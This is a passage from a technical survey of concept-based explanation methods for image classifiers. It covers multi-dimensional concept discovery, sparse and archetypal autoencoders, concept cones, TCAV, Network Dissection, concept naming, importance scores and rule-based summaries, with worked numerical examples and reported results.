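All of these methods represent a concept by a single direction. That may be too restrictive for something like a wheel, which produces different activations when seen from the side and from the front. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) instead defines a concept as a subspace, which can be a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent.

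To find these subspaces, MCD first writes each activation as a combination of as few other activations as possible. Activations that can be built from one another probably lie in the same subspace, so MCD puts them in the same cluster. It then runs PCA on each cluster to find the directions that span its subspace. Everything at right angles to all the subspaces goes into the residual.

As in ICE, the logit is the sum of a contribution from each concept, a contribution from the residual, and the constant. Vielhaben and colleagues show this breakdown for a photograph of a police van. The concepts roughly correspond to windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings, and tyres, and all of them raise the logit. The residual, which mainly covers the background, lowers it.

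They also measure how much of the class weights the concepts cover:

η = 1 − |w_R|² / |w|²

where w_R is the part of the class weights that lies in the residual's directions. A score of 1 means that the head ignores the residual completely for this class. Unlike the relative error, this score can't improve by reproducing details that the head doesn't use.

MCD needed 4.8 concepts on average over ten classes to reach a score of 0.5 on a ResNet-50, while PCA needed 146.7 single directions. Vielhaben and colleagues present this shorter list as a large gain in conciseness, but each MCD concept is more complicated than a single direction. The concepts have 44.2 dimensions each on average, so 4.8 of them contain about 212 directions, more than PCA used. Two pictures can both score highly on a 44-dimensional concept and still produce quite different activations in the network.

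Concepts can be too broad. When Vielhaben and colleagues formed the clusters with k-means, they needed only 2.7 concepts, but these had nearly 75 dimensions each and were hard to tell apart by eye. Forcing MCD's subspaces to be at right angles made one concept cover most of the object and left the others barely active.

The number of concepts needed also depends on how the network was trained. For the class "beach wagon", five MCD concepts reached a score of 0.89 on a ResNet-50 with its original weights, but only 0.49 on one trained with a newer procedure. Since the two networks have the same architecture, an analyst can't choose the number of concepts from the architecture alone.

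### Sparse autoencoders

NMF and k-means are practical for a single class, but they don't naturally work through data in small batches, as neural networks do during training. This makes them awkward to use on hundreds of millions of activations. A sparse autoencoder avoids the problem because it is itself a small neural network. Its encoder, usually a single layer, calculates the scores for an activation:

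u = σ(Wa + b)

where W and b are learned, and σ sets most of the results to zero. A common version called TopK keeps only the K largest scores. Others penalise the sum of the scores, so that a concept is active only if it improves the reconstruction enough. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as Vu. Training adjusts both parts until the reconstruction is close to the original.

The dictionary can contain more concepts than there are activations because each picture uses only a few of the concepts. One dictionary can therefore cover all of ImageNet.

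*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with older methods on several vision networks, including DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder. DINOv2's activations can be negative, which ordinary NMF doesn't allow, so the paper used two modified versions. With 2,000 concepts, about 10% of them active at a time, a TopK autoencoder reproduced 89.5% of the variation in the activations, while the two versions of NMF reproduced 67.4% and 55.5%.

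But the autoencoder's concepts were much less stable. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained it four times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and paired up the concepts from different runs. The average similarity was 0.54 for the TopK autoencoder, where 1 means identical sets of concepts, compared with about 0.93 for both versions of NMF. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in another run. An analyst could therefore arrive at a different explanation of the same classifier just because the seed was different.

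One reason is that several dictionaries can fit the same activations equally well. The activation (3, 2, 1) from the example above equals both 2×(1, 1, 0) + 1×(1, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0) + (1, 1, 1). Both use two non-negative concepts and leave no residual. But with the same class weights, the first divides the logit of 7 into 6 and 1, and the second divides it into 5 and 2.

A larger dataset rules out many alternatives but may not rule out all of them. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give an example with two observable states, each occurring half the time. In one account, two concepts are equally common and each always produces its own state. In another, the first concept is present three quarters of the time and produces the first state in two thirds of those cases and the second state in the rest. The second concept is present the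 remaining quarter of the time and always produces the second state. Both accounts predict the same distribution of states, so no amount of data can distinguish them. But when the second state occurs, the second concept is certain to be present under the first account and has only an even chance of being present under the other.

Choosing between dictionaries therefore requires extra assumptions about, for example, how concepts combine or how many are active at once. An explanation is only as reliable as these assumptions, and measuring the reconstruction error can't test them all.

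### The archetypal remedy and the dispute over it

Fel, Lubana and colleagues tried to stabilise the dictionary by tying it to real activations. They used k-means to reduce the data to 32,000 centroids. In their archetypal autoencoder, each concept vector must be a weighted average of these centroids, with non-negative weights that sum to one. If the only centroids were (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2), a concept vector could be (1, 1, 1), which is halfway between them, but not (0, 1, −1). A relaxed version lets each concept vector move a limited distance from such an average.

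On DINOv2, the relaxed version reproduced 89.3% of the variation, almost the same as TopK, while the similarity between runs rose from 0.54 to 0.93. The concepts include shadows of dogs, the edges of petals, and one that covers barbers but not their customers.

They also tested whether the dictionaries contained directions known to matter, by finding the concept vector closest to each class's weights. With 32,000 concepts on a ResNet-50, the average similarity was 0.31 for TopK and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal version. In another test, they made collages of four objects and checked whether the autoencoder had a separate concept for each object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 81% for TopK and 94% for the relaxed archetypal version. These percentages are less impressive than they look because each collage contained only four of the 9 to 20 objects in its set, so a concept that was never active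 would already be right 56% to 80% of the time. Even so, the relaxed archetypal version did considerably better than the alternatives.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the explanation for the improved stability. The archetypal runs all start from the same k-means centroids, so their dictionaries are identical before training begins, while the standard autoencoders start from different random dictionaries. They argue that the comparison therefore shows only that the archetypal runs stayed close together, not that independent runs arrive at the same concepts.

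They tested this by giving a standard TopK autoencoder the same fixed start, using the example code that Fel, Lubana and colleagues published. The autoencoder was trained on DINOv2's activations for pictures of rabbits. Distance is the average difference between matched concepts in two runs, so a lower distance means more stable concepts.

| Autoencoder | Distance between runs | Variation reproduced |
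|---|---|---|
| Standard, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, fixed start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Standard, fixed start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

Once it had the same advantage, the standard autoencoder became far more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations slightly better. Brzozowski and Chung also tested archetypal autoencoders with different random starts on a language model, where they converged more slowly than standard ones.

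Similarity between concept vectors also depends on the angle between them as measured from zero, so if all the activations lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, even unrelated concept vectors will seem similar. The average similarity between the DINOv2 centroids fell from 0.30 to about zero once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation. They report that the published example code omits this step, although the 2025 paper describes a version of it.

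The vision experiment covers only one class and one set of training settings, but it separates the effect of the archetypal constraint from that of the shared start, which the original comparison did not. Its results make the shared start the more likely cause of the stability. A fixed start is still useful to someone who needs to reproduce an explanation exactly, but it provides no evidence that the network uses those concepts. Brzozowski and Chung didn't test whether the better results on class weights and collages also come from the k-means start.

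### Concept cones

If several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, one might choose between them by checking which contains concepts people already recognise. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) develops this idea geometrically.

A concept cone is the set of all activations that a dictionary can produce with non-negative scores. For example, the concept vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) can only produce activations whose second and third numbers are equal. The activation (3, 2, 1) lies outside this cone, so the two concepts left a residual. The concept vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) leave no residual because their cone contains this activation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also describes a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions as lying in a cone.

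Rocchi and colleagues point out that concept bottleneck models also have concept cones. These models learn a direction for each labelled property, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and their concept scores are never negative. Researchers can therefore check whether an autoencoder's cone contains the labelled directions, and whether it can build each of them from only a few of its own concepts. The labelled concepts are a partial reference, because a good autoencoder should recover many of them but may also find concepts that nobody labelled.

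Being inside the cone is a weak test. Rocchi and colleagues compared a trained TopK autoencoder with an untrained one whose weights were random. On ResNet-50 activations from ImageNet, the trained cone covered 17% of the labelled directions, measured by squared length, and the random cone covered 87%. They attribute the random cone's high coverage to its lack of structure, because directions scattered widely enough can be combined to produce almost any other direction.

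Other measures did favour the trained autoencoder. A linear formula using its scores predicted 71% of the variation in the labelled concepts' scores, compared with 32% for the random one. Rocchi and colleagues also compared each autoencoder's 20 most active concepts with the 20 most active labelled concepts for the same picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.14 for the trained autoencoder and 0.04 for the random one. The trained autoencoder's scores therefore contained much of the information about the labelled concepts, but that information was spread across many concepts, and a person reading the top 20 would seldom see the expected ones.

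The comparison of autoencoders is less conclusive. With a ResNet-50 on a dataset of birds, the archetypal autoencoder covered 54% of the labelled directions and the TopK autoencoder covered 25%, but both predicted about 96% of the variation in the labelled scores. A random autoencoder had covered 65% and predicted 85% on the same dataset, so there is little room to show an improvement on either measure.

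Rocchi and colleagues found that dictionaries about twice as large as the number of activations gave the best balance between covering the labelled concepts and matching them individually. This recommendation applies to recovering a particular list of human concepts, and someone looking for unexpected cues might reasonably choose a larger dictionary.

### Making independent runs agree

Several groups proposed changes to the autoencoder in 2026. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello analysed mathematically why dictionaries differ between runs and made small changes to TopK that improved both its stability and its reconstruction. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) ties each concept's encoder weights to its concept vector, which improved stability in tests on a language model.

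*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the instability to the encoder. The encoder has to calculate all the scores in a single pass, which is fast but inaccurate, and training then adjusts the concept vectors to fit these scores.

They checked this on artificial activations made from a known dictionary. They trained a standard autoencoder with 3,072 concepts, then froze its dictionary and solved for the best scores for each activation separately. This raised the correlation with the true scores from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 concepts, the learned dictionary was badly wrong and recalculating the scores made almost no difference, so better scores are needed during training and not only afterwards.

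Their method, ConSDL, removes the encoder. For each activation, it looks for non-negative scores that minimise

½|a − Vu|² + λ(u₁ + … + u_k)

where λ controls how few concepts are active. (The formula leaves out a constant that the method adds to every reconstruction.) The penalty also makes the remaining scores too small, so ConSDL recalculates them without it, keeping the same active concepts. It then updates the dictionary and repeats the process. A second penalty discourages concepts that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

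On the artificial data, ConSDL recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings. On two vision encoders and two language models, the average similarity between dictionaries from different runs was 0.84. This was 17.6% higher than the average of six kinds of sparse autoencoder, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The improvement over the best alternative was larger for the scores, whose correlation between runs was 0.78, or 13.3% higher. The archetypal autoencoder was not among the six, so these results don't show whether it works better than ConSDL.

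The larger dictionaries also contained more detailed concepts. On CLIP, another general-purpose encoder, a standard autoencoder had one concept for beer bottles in general, while ConSDL had separate concepts for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. About 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 concepts reappeared in other runs, compared with about 4,000 for the standard autoencoder.

A stability score can be misleading if the dictionary contains near-duplicate concepts. When Choi and colleagues removed the penalty on similar concepts, the similarity between runs on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85. But 5,564 of the concepts were near-duplicates, which are easy to match across runs. Reports of stability should therefore include the number of duplicates, as theirs does.

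ConSDL takes longer to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models. Its runs also agreed with each other less on real activations than on artificial ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that real networks may have more concepts, with more uneven frequencies, or may represent some concepts in ways that no single direction can capture.

Agreement between independent runs is still useful evidence. In the artificial data, where the right answer was known, dictionaries that agreed more closely with one another tended to be closer to it, with a correlation of 0.90. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that autoencoders trained on language models learned a large group of concepts that reappeared between runs and others that did not. The stable group almost disappeared when the language model's weights were random. An analyst explaining an image classifier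 could train the autoencoder several times from different starting points and use only the concepts that recur.

### Finding what activates a concept

A concept vector is a list of numbers, so researchers usually interpret it by looking at the image patches where its score is highest. This can be misleading in a vision transformer, where self-attention can make a concept active at one patch because of something elsewhere in the image. For example, a concept might score highest on a patch of wall because of the bed in front of it, and an analyst who looked only at that patch would conclude that the concept was about walls.

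Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, address this by tracing each activation back through the network to the pixels that contributed to it, wherever they are in the image, and interpreting the concept from those pixels. The trace depends on the method used to assign credit to pixels, so it can introduce its own errors. But the location of a high score is already known to be unreliable in a transformer, and tracing lets the analyst check it before naming the concept.

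## Naming the concepts and estimating how much each one matters

A concept vector from NMF or a sparse autoencoder comes without a name, so an analyst has to work out what it represents. In an older approach, the analyst first chooses a concept, such as stripes, then collects pictures of it and looks for a matching vector inside the classifier. With either approach, the analyst must also estimate how much the concept affects the classifier's decisions.

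### Testing a concept chosen in advance

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. For some concepts, 30 examples were enough.
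2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped examples.
4. For each zebra picture, calculate the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the zebra logit changes as the activations move along v.
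5. Count the share of zebra pictures with a positive derivative. This share is the TCAV score.

The directional derivative for a picture x is

S(x) = ∇g_c(h(x)) · v

where the gradient, ∇g_c(h(x)), lists how quickly the logit for class c changes with each activation. Suppose a layer has only two activations, the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), and there are five zebra pictures:

| Picture | Gradient of the zebra logit | Directional derivative |
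|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0, 2) | 1.6 |
| 5 | (3, −1) | 1.0 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score doesn't depend on the size of the derivatives, so a concept that raised the logit very slightly in every picture would score 1, higher than stripes do here.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. This test removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for zebras. But a concept can pass the test without mattering much. If the 500 scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 would be enough to pass.

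Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then measured how well each network classified the pictures without captions. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and TCAV gave the picture a high score each time. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture when more of the captions were wrong, and the picture's TCAV score rose too. The experiment is small, but it checks the scores against an independent measure of what the networks relied on.

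TCAV is well suited to checking whether a classifier relies on a concept that someone already suspects. In two widely used networks, Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". However, it can't reveal a cue that nobody thought to test.

### Errors in the concept vector

The choice of random pictures can change the TCAV score considerably. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that an analyst might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. In their experiments, though, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this mainly to pictures whose derivative is so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector can flip its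 sign.

Averaging the TCAV scores from s independent runs divides the variance by s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend splitting a fixed supply of random pictures into many runs of modest size when the goal is a stable TCAV score, and using as many pictures as possible in one run when the goal is a stable concept activation vector.

A vector can also be stable and point in the wrong direction. Suppose stripes add 1 to the first of two activations, while brighter lighting adds the same amount to both. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the lighting, so the vector that best separates striped from unstriped pictures is (1, −1). But adding stripes to a picture changes only the first activation, so the true direction is (1, 0). If the gradient is (1, 2), the derivative is 1 along the true direction and 1 − 2 = −1 along the separating vector. Someone using TCAV would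 conclude that stripes lower the logit when they raise it.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, analysed this problem and proposed instead subtracting the average activations for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it. In the example, this gives (1, 0) as long as the lighting is the same on average in both sets. They tested the method by adding known concepts to pictures, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. On three datasets, at every convolutional layer of the VGG16 network, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the linear classifier's vector was, even though the classifier separated the examples better. Accuracy at separating examples is therefore a poor guide to whether a vector represents the concept.

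Wenkmann and Garreau found that different ways of calculating the vector gave very similar results, but they had no known true direction to compare them with. They favour the difference of averages because it is faster and at least as stable for the same amount of computing.

### Matching neurons to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) started with a network's neurons and looked for a name for each one. They assembled Broden, a probe dataset of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

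Bau and colleagues treat each channel of a convolutional layer as one neuron, with a value at every position in the grid. For each neuron, they find the threshold that its values exceed at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They enlarge the grid to the size of the picture, mark the area above the threshold, and compare it with each labelled region:

overlap score = pixels in both areas / pixels in either area

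Both counts cover the whole dataset. The neuron is named after the concept with the highest score, provided that score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two areas of the same size need to share only about 8% of their pixels to pass it.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether neurons are easier to name than other directions in activation space. In AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, they replaced the neurons of one layer with random mixtures of them that preserved all the information. The number of distinct concepts they could match fell by 80%. Single neurons are therefore much easier to name than random directions, but the experiment doesn't compare them with directions chosen by a method such as NMF.

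### How the labelled images change the explanation

TCAV and Network Dissection both depend on labelled images that usually come from outside the classifier's training data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when these images change. They used two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same ResNet-18, which was trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene.

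The simplest method fits a weighted sum of labelled concepts to the classifier's outputs. For "bedroom", the top concepts were bed, cup, tapestry, lamp and blind with labels from ADE20k, and bed, frame, wood, sofa and bedclothes with labels from Pascal. For a hockey arena, the ADE20k labels gave grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while the Pascal labels gave plaything and road.

The other methods were also sensitive to the dataset. Of 123 neurons that Ramaswamy and colleagues named with Network Dissection, 60 received very different names from the two datasets. One was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. For TCAV, they compared the vectors from the two datasets for each of 32 concepts. The average cosine similarity was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Yet the vectors were good at recognising their concepts within their own datasets.

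Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets' images are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. The error that Pahde and colleagues describe may also contribute, since a linear classifier adjusts its vector to whatever else varies in the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data, but few datasets have the necessary labels.

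Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether a classifier could be using some of the concepts in its explanations. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" assumes that the network can recognise toilets and uses them to recognise bathrooms. They trained linear models to recognise the concepts from a ResNet-18's activations, and measured performance with a version of average precision adjusted for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes. For a dataset of birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

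The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts most important to its explanation ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". All ten scene classes examined had at least one concept that was harder to recognise than the class. This is a good reason to doubt such explanations, but the comparison favours the classes, because the network had been fully trained to recognise them, while the concepts were recognised using only a linear model on top of existing activations.

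Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants online to test how many concepts people can use. Participants looked at a picture, ticked the concepts they could see, and tried to work out which of four classes the model had chosen. Another group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted | Median time per picture |
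|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept explanations, the predicted answer was the class that scored highest given the concepts participants had ticked. With longer lists, participants took more time and missed more concepts, and the predictions didn't improve. Even the shortest list was only slightly better than example pictures.

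When asked to trade simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is the upper limit. They base this limit on preference, though participants were already noticeably worse at recognizing concepts when there were 16. Developers might accept longer lists than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

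### Naming concepts found without labels

Analysts usually name an extracted concept by looking at the image crops where it scores highest. Fel and colleagues show the top crops for each concept in the class "rabbit", so readers can see the evidence and disagree with the name. But the top crops usually have several features in common. Crops from a zebra's side share stripes, short fur and a lack of colour, and any of these could activate the concept.

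Testing a concept vector on other kinds of pictures can help in naming it. Kim and colleagues learned a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes. Pinstripes came first, which suggests that the vector partly represents business clothing. "Chief executive" is therefore a misleading name for the vector, even though it correctly describes the pictures used to make it.

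Annotators can check a proposed name against the images. Bau and colleagues showed people 15 pictures with a neuron's most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of those regions. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people accepted 91% of the names written by other people and 71% of those from Network Dissection. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human-written names but only 37% of Network Dissection's, because Broden has few words for simple patterns. These percentages exclude neurons for which people had rejected the human-written name, so they overstate how easy a typical neuron is to name.

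A name can fit a neuron's top regions without correctly describing what the neuron responds to. Network Dissection named one neuron "crosswalk", while a person named it "horizontal lines". Both names could fit the same highlighted regions, but only "horizontal lines" implies that the neuron would also respond to a window blind. An analyst could test which name is better by running pictures of blinds through the network.

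Vision-language models such as CLIP can name concepts automatically. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a picture and its description similar activations. Text-To-Concept converts a classifier's activations for a whole picture into CLIP activations, then finds the phrases with the closest activations. But these phrases may describe the picture rather than the reason for the classifier's decision. In one example, the classifier recognised a cat, but Text-To-Concept returned "cushions".

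Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, tried to fix this with TEXTER. It identifies the six neurons or sparse autoencoder concepts that contributed most to the decision, then generates an image that activates them as strongly as possible. It converts that image's activations into CLIP's format and chooses the closest of 130 candidate phrases. For the cat, it returned "whisker spots".

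The artificial pictures seem to preserve what the classifier used. With the sparse autoencoder, a vision transformer gave 99% of them the same label as the original photograph, compared with 11% without it. The evidence for the phrases is weaker. On a ResNet-50, the average CLIP similarity was 0.227 for TEXTER's phrases, 0.207 for Text-To-Concept's and 0.205 for phrases chosen at random. But this test compared the phrases with TEXTER's own artificial pictures, which favours TEXTER.

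The way the candidate phrases are generated also favours plausible names. A language model generates 100 of the 130 phrases from the predicted class alone, and a vision-language model generates the other 30 from the picture and the class. If a classifier recognised cats by a photographer's watermark, the candidates might not include a phrase that describes the watermark.

A name can fit the predicted class better than the picture. In another example, a classifier misclassified a water snake as a stick insect, and TEXTER returned "slender antennae". Yamauchi and colleagues infer that the network had treated twigs in the background as parts of an insect. This is reasonable, but "twigs" would have been more useful to someone trying to fix the error. TEXTER also explains one prediction at a time, so a global explanation would require combining its phrases across many pictures.

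### Comparing importance scores

Fel and colleagues showed that most concept importance scores adapt older methods for scoring pixels. The adapted methods replace the activations with the reconstruction uVᵀ, change the concept scores u, and measure how the logit changes.

- **Gradient:** how quickly the logit changes as one concept score increases. TCAV counts how often this is positive.
- **Occlusion:** how far the logit falls when one concept score is set to zero.
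- **Integrated gradients:** the average gradient as all the concept scores rise from zero to their actual values, multiplied by the concept's score.
- **Sobol indices:** the share of the logit's variance that involves a concept when all the concept scores are scaled down by random amounts. CRAFT uses these.

At the last layer, a concept's exact contribution to the logit is its score multiplied by its weight, as in ICE. Suppose a picture of a zebra contains three concepts:

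| Concept | Score | Gradient (weight) | Exact contribution | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 3 | 3 | 18% |
| Grass | 4 | 1 | 4 | 32% |
| Saddle | 2.5 | −2 | −5 | 50% |

Occlusion and integrated gradients both give the exact contributions. The gradient ranks stripes above grass because it doesn't account for how strongly each concept is present. The Sobol index ranks the saddle first because it measures the size of an effect but not its direction. In a linear layer, this index is the squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. TCAV is even less informative here because the gradient at the last layer is the same for every picture, so each concept vector can only score 0 or 1.

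Exact contributions are also easy to average over a class. When concept scores can't be negative, as with NMF, a concept's contributions have the same sign in every picture, so they can't cancel out the way the effect of snow did in the wolf example.

Fel and colleagues proved that occlusion, integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the concept score, and a random-masking method called RISE are all optimal at the last layer on three tests. The first test removes concepts in order of importance and measures how quickly the logit falls. The second adds them back to an empty picture. The third removes random groups of concepts and checks whether each group's total importance matches the drop in the logit.

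The proof works because contributions to a linear layer add up. Removing grass from the example lowers the logit by 4 whether or not the stripes are still there. For any given number of removals, removing the concepts with the largest contributions therefore lowers the logit the most, and all four methods rank concepts from largest contribution to smallest.

In earlier layers, the effect of one concept can depend on another. Suppose the logit is

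4 × max(stripes, mane) + grass

and all three scores are 1, for a total of 5. Removing only the stripes has no effect because the mane is still there, and vice versa. Occlusion therefore gives both concepts an importance of 0 and gives grass an importance of 1. Someone who followed this ranking and removed two concepts would lower the logit to 4, but removing the stripes and the mane would have lowered it to 1. When Fel and colleagues tested eight methods across the blocks of a ResNet-50, the scores generally became more faithful towards the end of the network.

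Even at the last layer, "optimal" means only optimal on tests that change the concept scores in the reconstruction. These tests don't measure the effect of the residual or show whether the concepts have the right names.

### Estimating importance over a whole class

Wu, Su and colleagues (2020) object in *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution* that TCAV's global score only combines separate local ones. Each gradient describes the network only near one picture, except at the last linear layer. Their method, Attacking for Interpretability (AfI), looks for a single pattern of small pixel changes that makes the network misclassify as many pictures of a class as possible. The pattern must also work when the pictures are slightly noisy or rotated.

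AfI then measures how much each neuron's activation falls, on average, when the pattern is applied. The neurons whose activations fall most count as the most important for the class. AfI combines these neurons into one detector and tests how well it distinguishes pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from unrelated pictures. The better the detector does, the more important the concept.

Wu and colleagues tested AfI on 100 ImageNet classes and three networks. The patterns reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 88% to 10%. To check the neuron scores, they trained small classifiers to recognise each class from the combined detectors. For the ResNet-50, these classifiers averaged 96% accuracy with AfI and 89% with averaged gradients. AfI was also better than TCAV at choosing concepts whose removal lowered the network's accuracy. Adding AfI's top five concepts to a blank image restored more than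 74% of the original accuracy on all three networks.

These results support looking for importance across a whole class, at least in the middle layers. But the pixel patterns are artificial, and may suppress neurons in ways that ordinary pictures never do. The concept scores also measure how well the important neurons can detect a concept, which is different from how much the concept changes the logit. A network might detect grass well with the neurons it uses for zebras and still classify the image as a zebra when the grass is removed.

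## Summarising many decisions as clusters, rules and decision trees

Estimating how much each concept matters in each picture produces 1,000 lists of numbers for a class of 1,000 pictures. The simplest summary is an average, but an average can describe a decision the classifier never makes. Suppose that in half of the pictures, stripes add 6 to the zebra logit and the mane adds nothing, and in the other half the reverse is true. On average, each adds 3, which wrongly suggests that the classifier uses both in the same picture. Researchers try to avoid this by grouping similar decisions, or by writing a separate rule for each kind of decision.

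### Grouping similar decisions

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. The analyst computes a saliency map for every picture of a class and shrinks the maps to the same size. Spectral clustering links each map to those most like it and divides the maps into groups with many links inside them and few between them. A person then inspects some pictures from each group.

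SpRAy found four groups of decisions when applied to an older kind of classifier, not a neural network, that recognised horses in a standard collection of photographs. In one group, the classifier responded to a horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the remaining two, it responded to a source tag, a line of text in the corner naming the archive the photograph came from. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. Removing the tag stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a car made the classifier label the picture as a horse. Ordinary accuracy tests had not revealed the problem because the test pictures had tags too.

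The tag produced two groups because some photographs were upright and others wide, so it appeared in different places once the maps had the same shape. SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it works well for a cue that stays in one corner but could scatter a cue that moves around, such as a ball, over many groups.

The strategic cluster graphs that Fel and colleagues proposed in their 2023 comparison avoid this by grouping pictures by their concept importance scores. Two pictures are close if the same concepts mattered in both, wherever those concepts appeared. The five espresso strategies came from such a graph. For the class "zucchini", the groups included sliced zucchini, the spotted skin and plants in a vegetable garden.

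An analyst has to look at the pictures in a cluster and guess what they have in common, because clustering gives no explicit condition for membership. Two analysts may guess differently. With a rule, the condition is explicit, so others can check it on new pictures.

### Finding the objects that are enough

The rules of Vasu and colleagues start from the smallest sets of labelled objects that keep a single picture's score high when the rest is blurred. A set of objects S is sufficient if

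f_y(x_S) ≥ 0.95 f_y(x)

where f_y(x) is the score for class y on the original picture and f_y(x_S) is the score when only the objects in S are sharp. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set within it is also sufficient. One picture can have several minimal sets.

Testing every combination of objects would take too long, so the method uses beam search, which keeps only the most promising combinations at each step. Suppose a bedroom picture has a score of 10, so that a set needs 9.5 to pass:

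1. The search tries each object alone. The bed scores 9, the wall 6, the floor 4 and the lamp 2. None passes, and the search keeps the best three, which drops the lamp.
2. It adds one more object to each of the three. The bed and wall score 9.7 and the bed and lamp 9.6, so both pairs pass. The other pairs fail, and the search continues from the best three of these.
3. It finds larger sets that pass, such as the bed, floor and wall, but deletes them because they contain a smaller set that already passed.

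The explanation for this picture is "bed and wall, or bed and lamp". This form is called monotone disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives, or clauses, that each require certain objects to be present. No clause can require an object to be absent, so the explanation can't show that a classifier predicted "bedroom" partly because there was no oven.

For a picture with 20 objects, finding sets of up to three this way takes at most 131 runs of the classifier, compared with 1,350 for an exhaustive search. But the search can miss a set whose objects score poorly until all of them are visible. Vasu and colleagues prove that it finds every minimal set if it keeps enough candidates and if revealing another object never lowers the score. The second condition doesn't always hold. In one of their experiments, showing a single minimal set gave 103% of the original score on average, so in some pictures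 the hidden objects must have been lowering it.

The 95% threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, because the published algorithm applies it to a logit. Adding 10 to every logit would change neither the label nor the probabilities, but it would turn a score of 10 into 20 and double the permitted drop from 0.5 to 1. Keeping 95% of a logit doesn't guarantee the same label either, because blurring may raise the score of another class.

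### Covering a whole class

To explain a class, Vasu and colleagues collect the minimal sets from all its pictures and look for a short list that includes at least one set from each picture. Finding the shortest such list is intractable in general, so they use greedy set cover. The algorithm picks the set that accounts for the most pictures, removes those pictures, and repeats until none are left.

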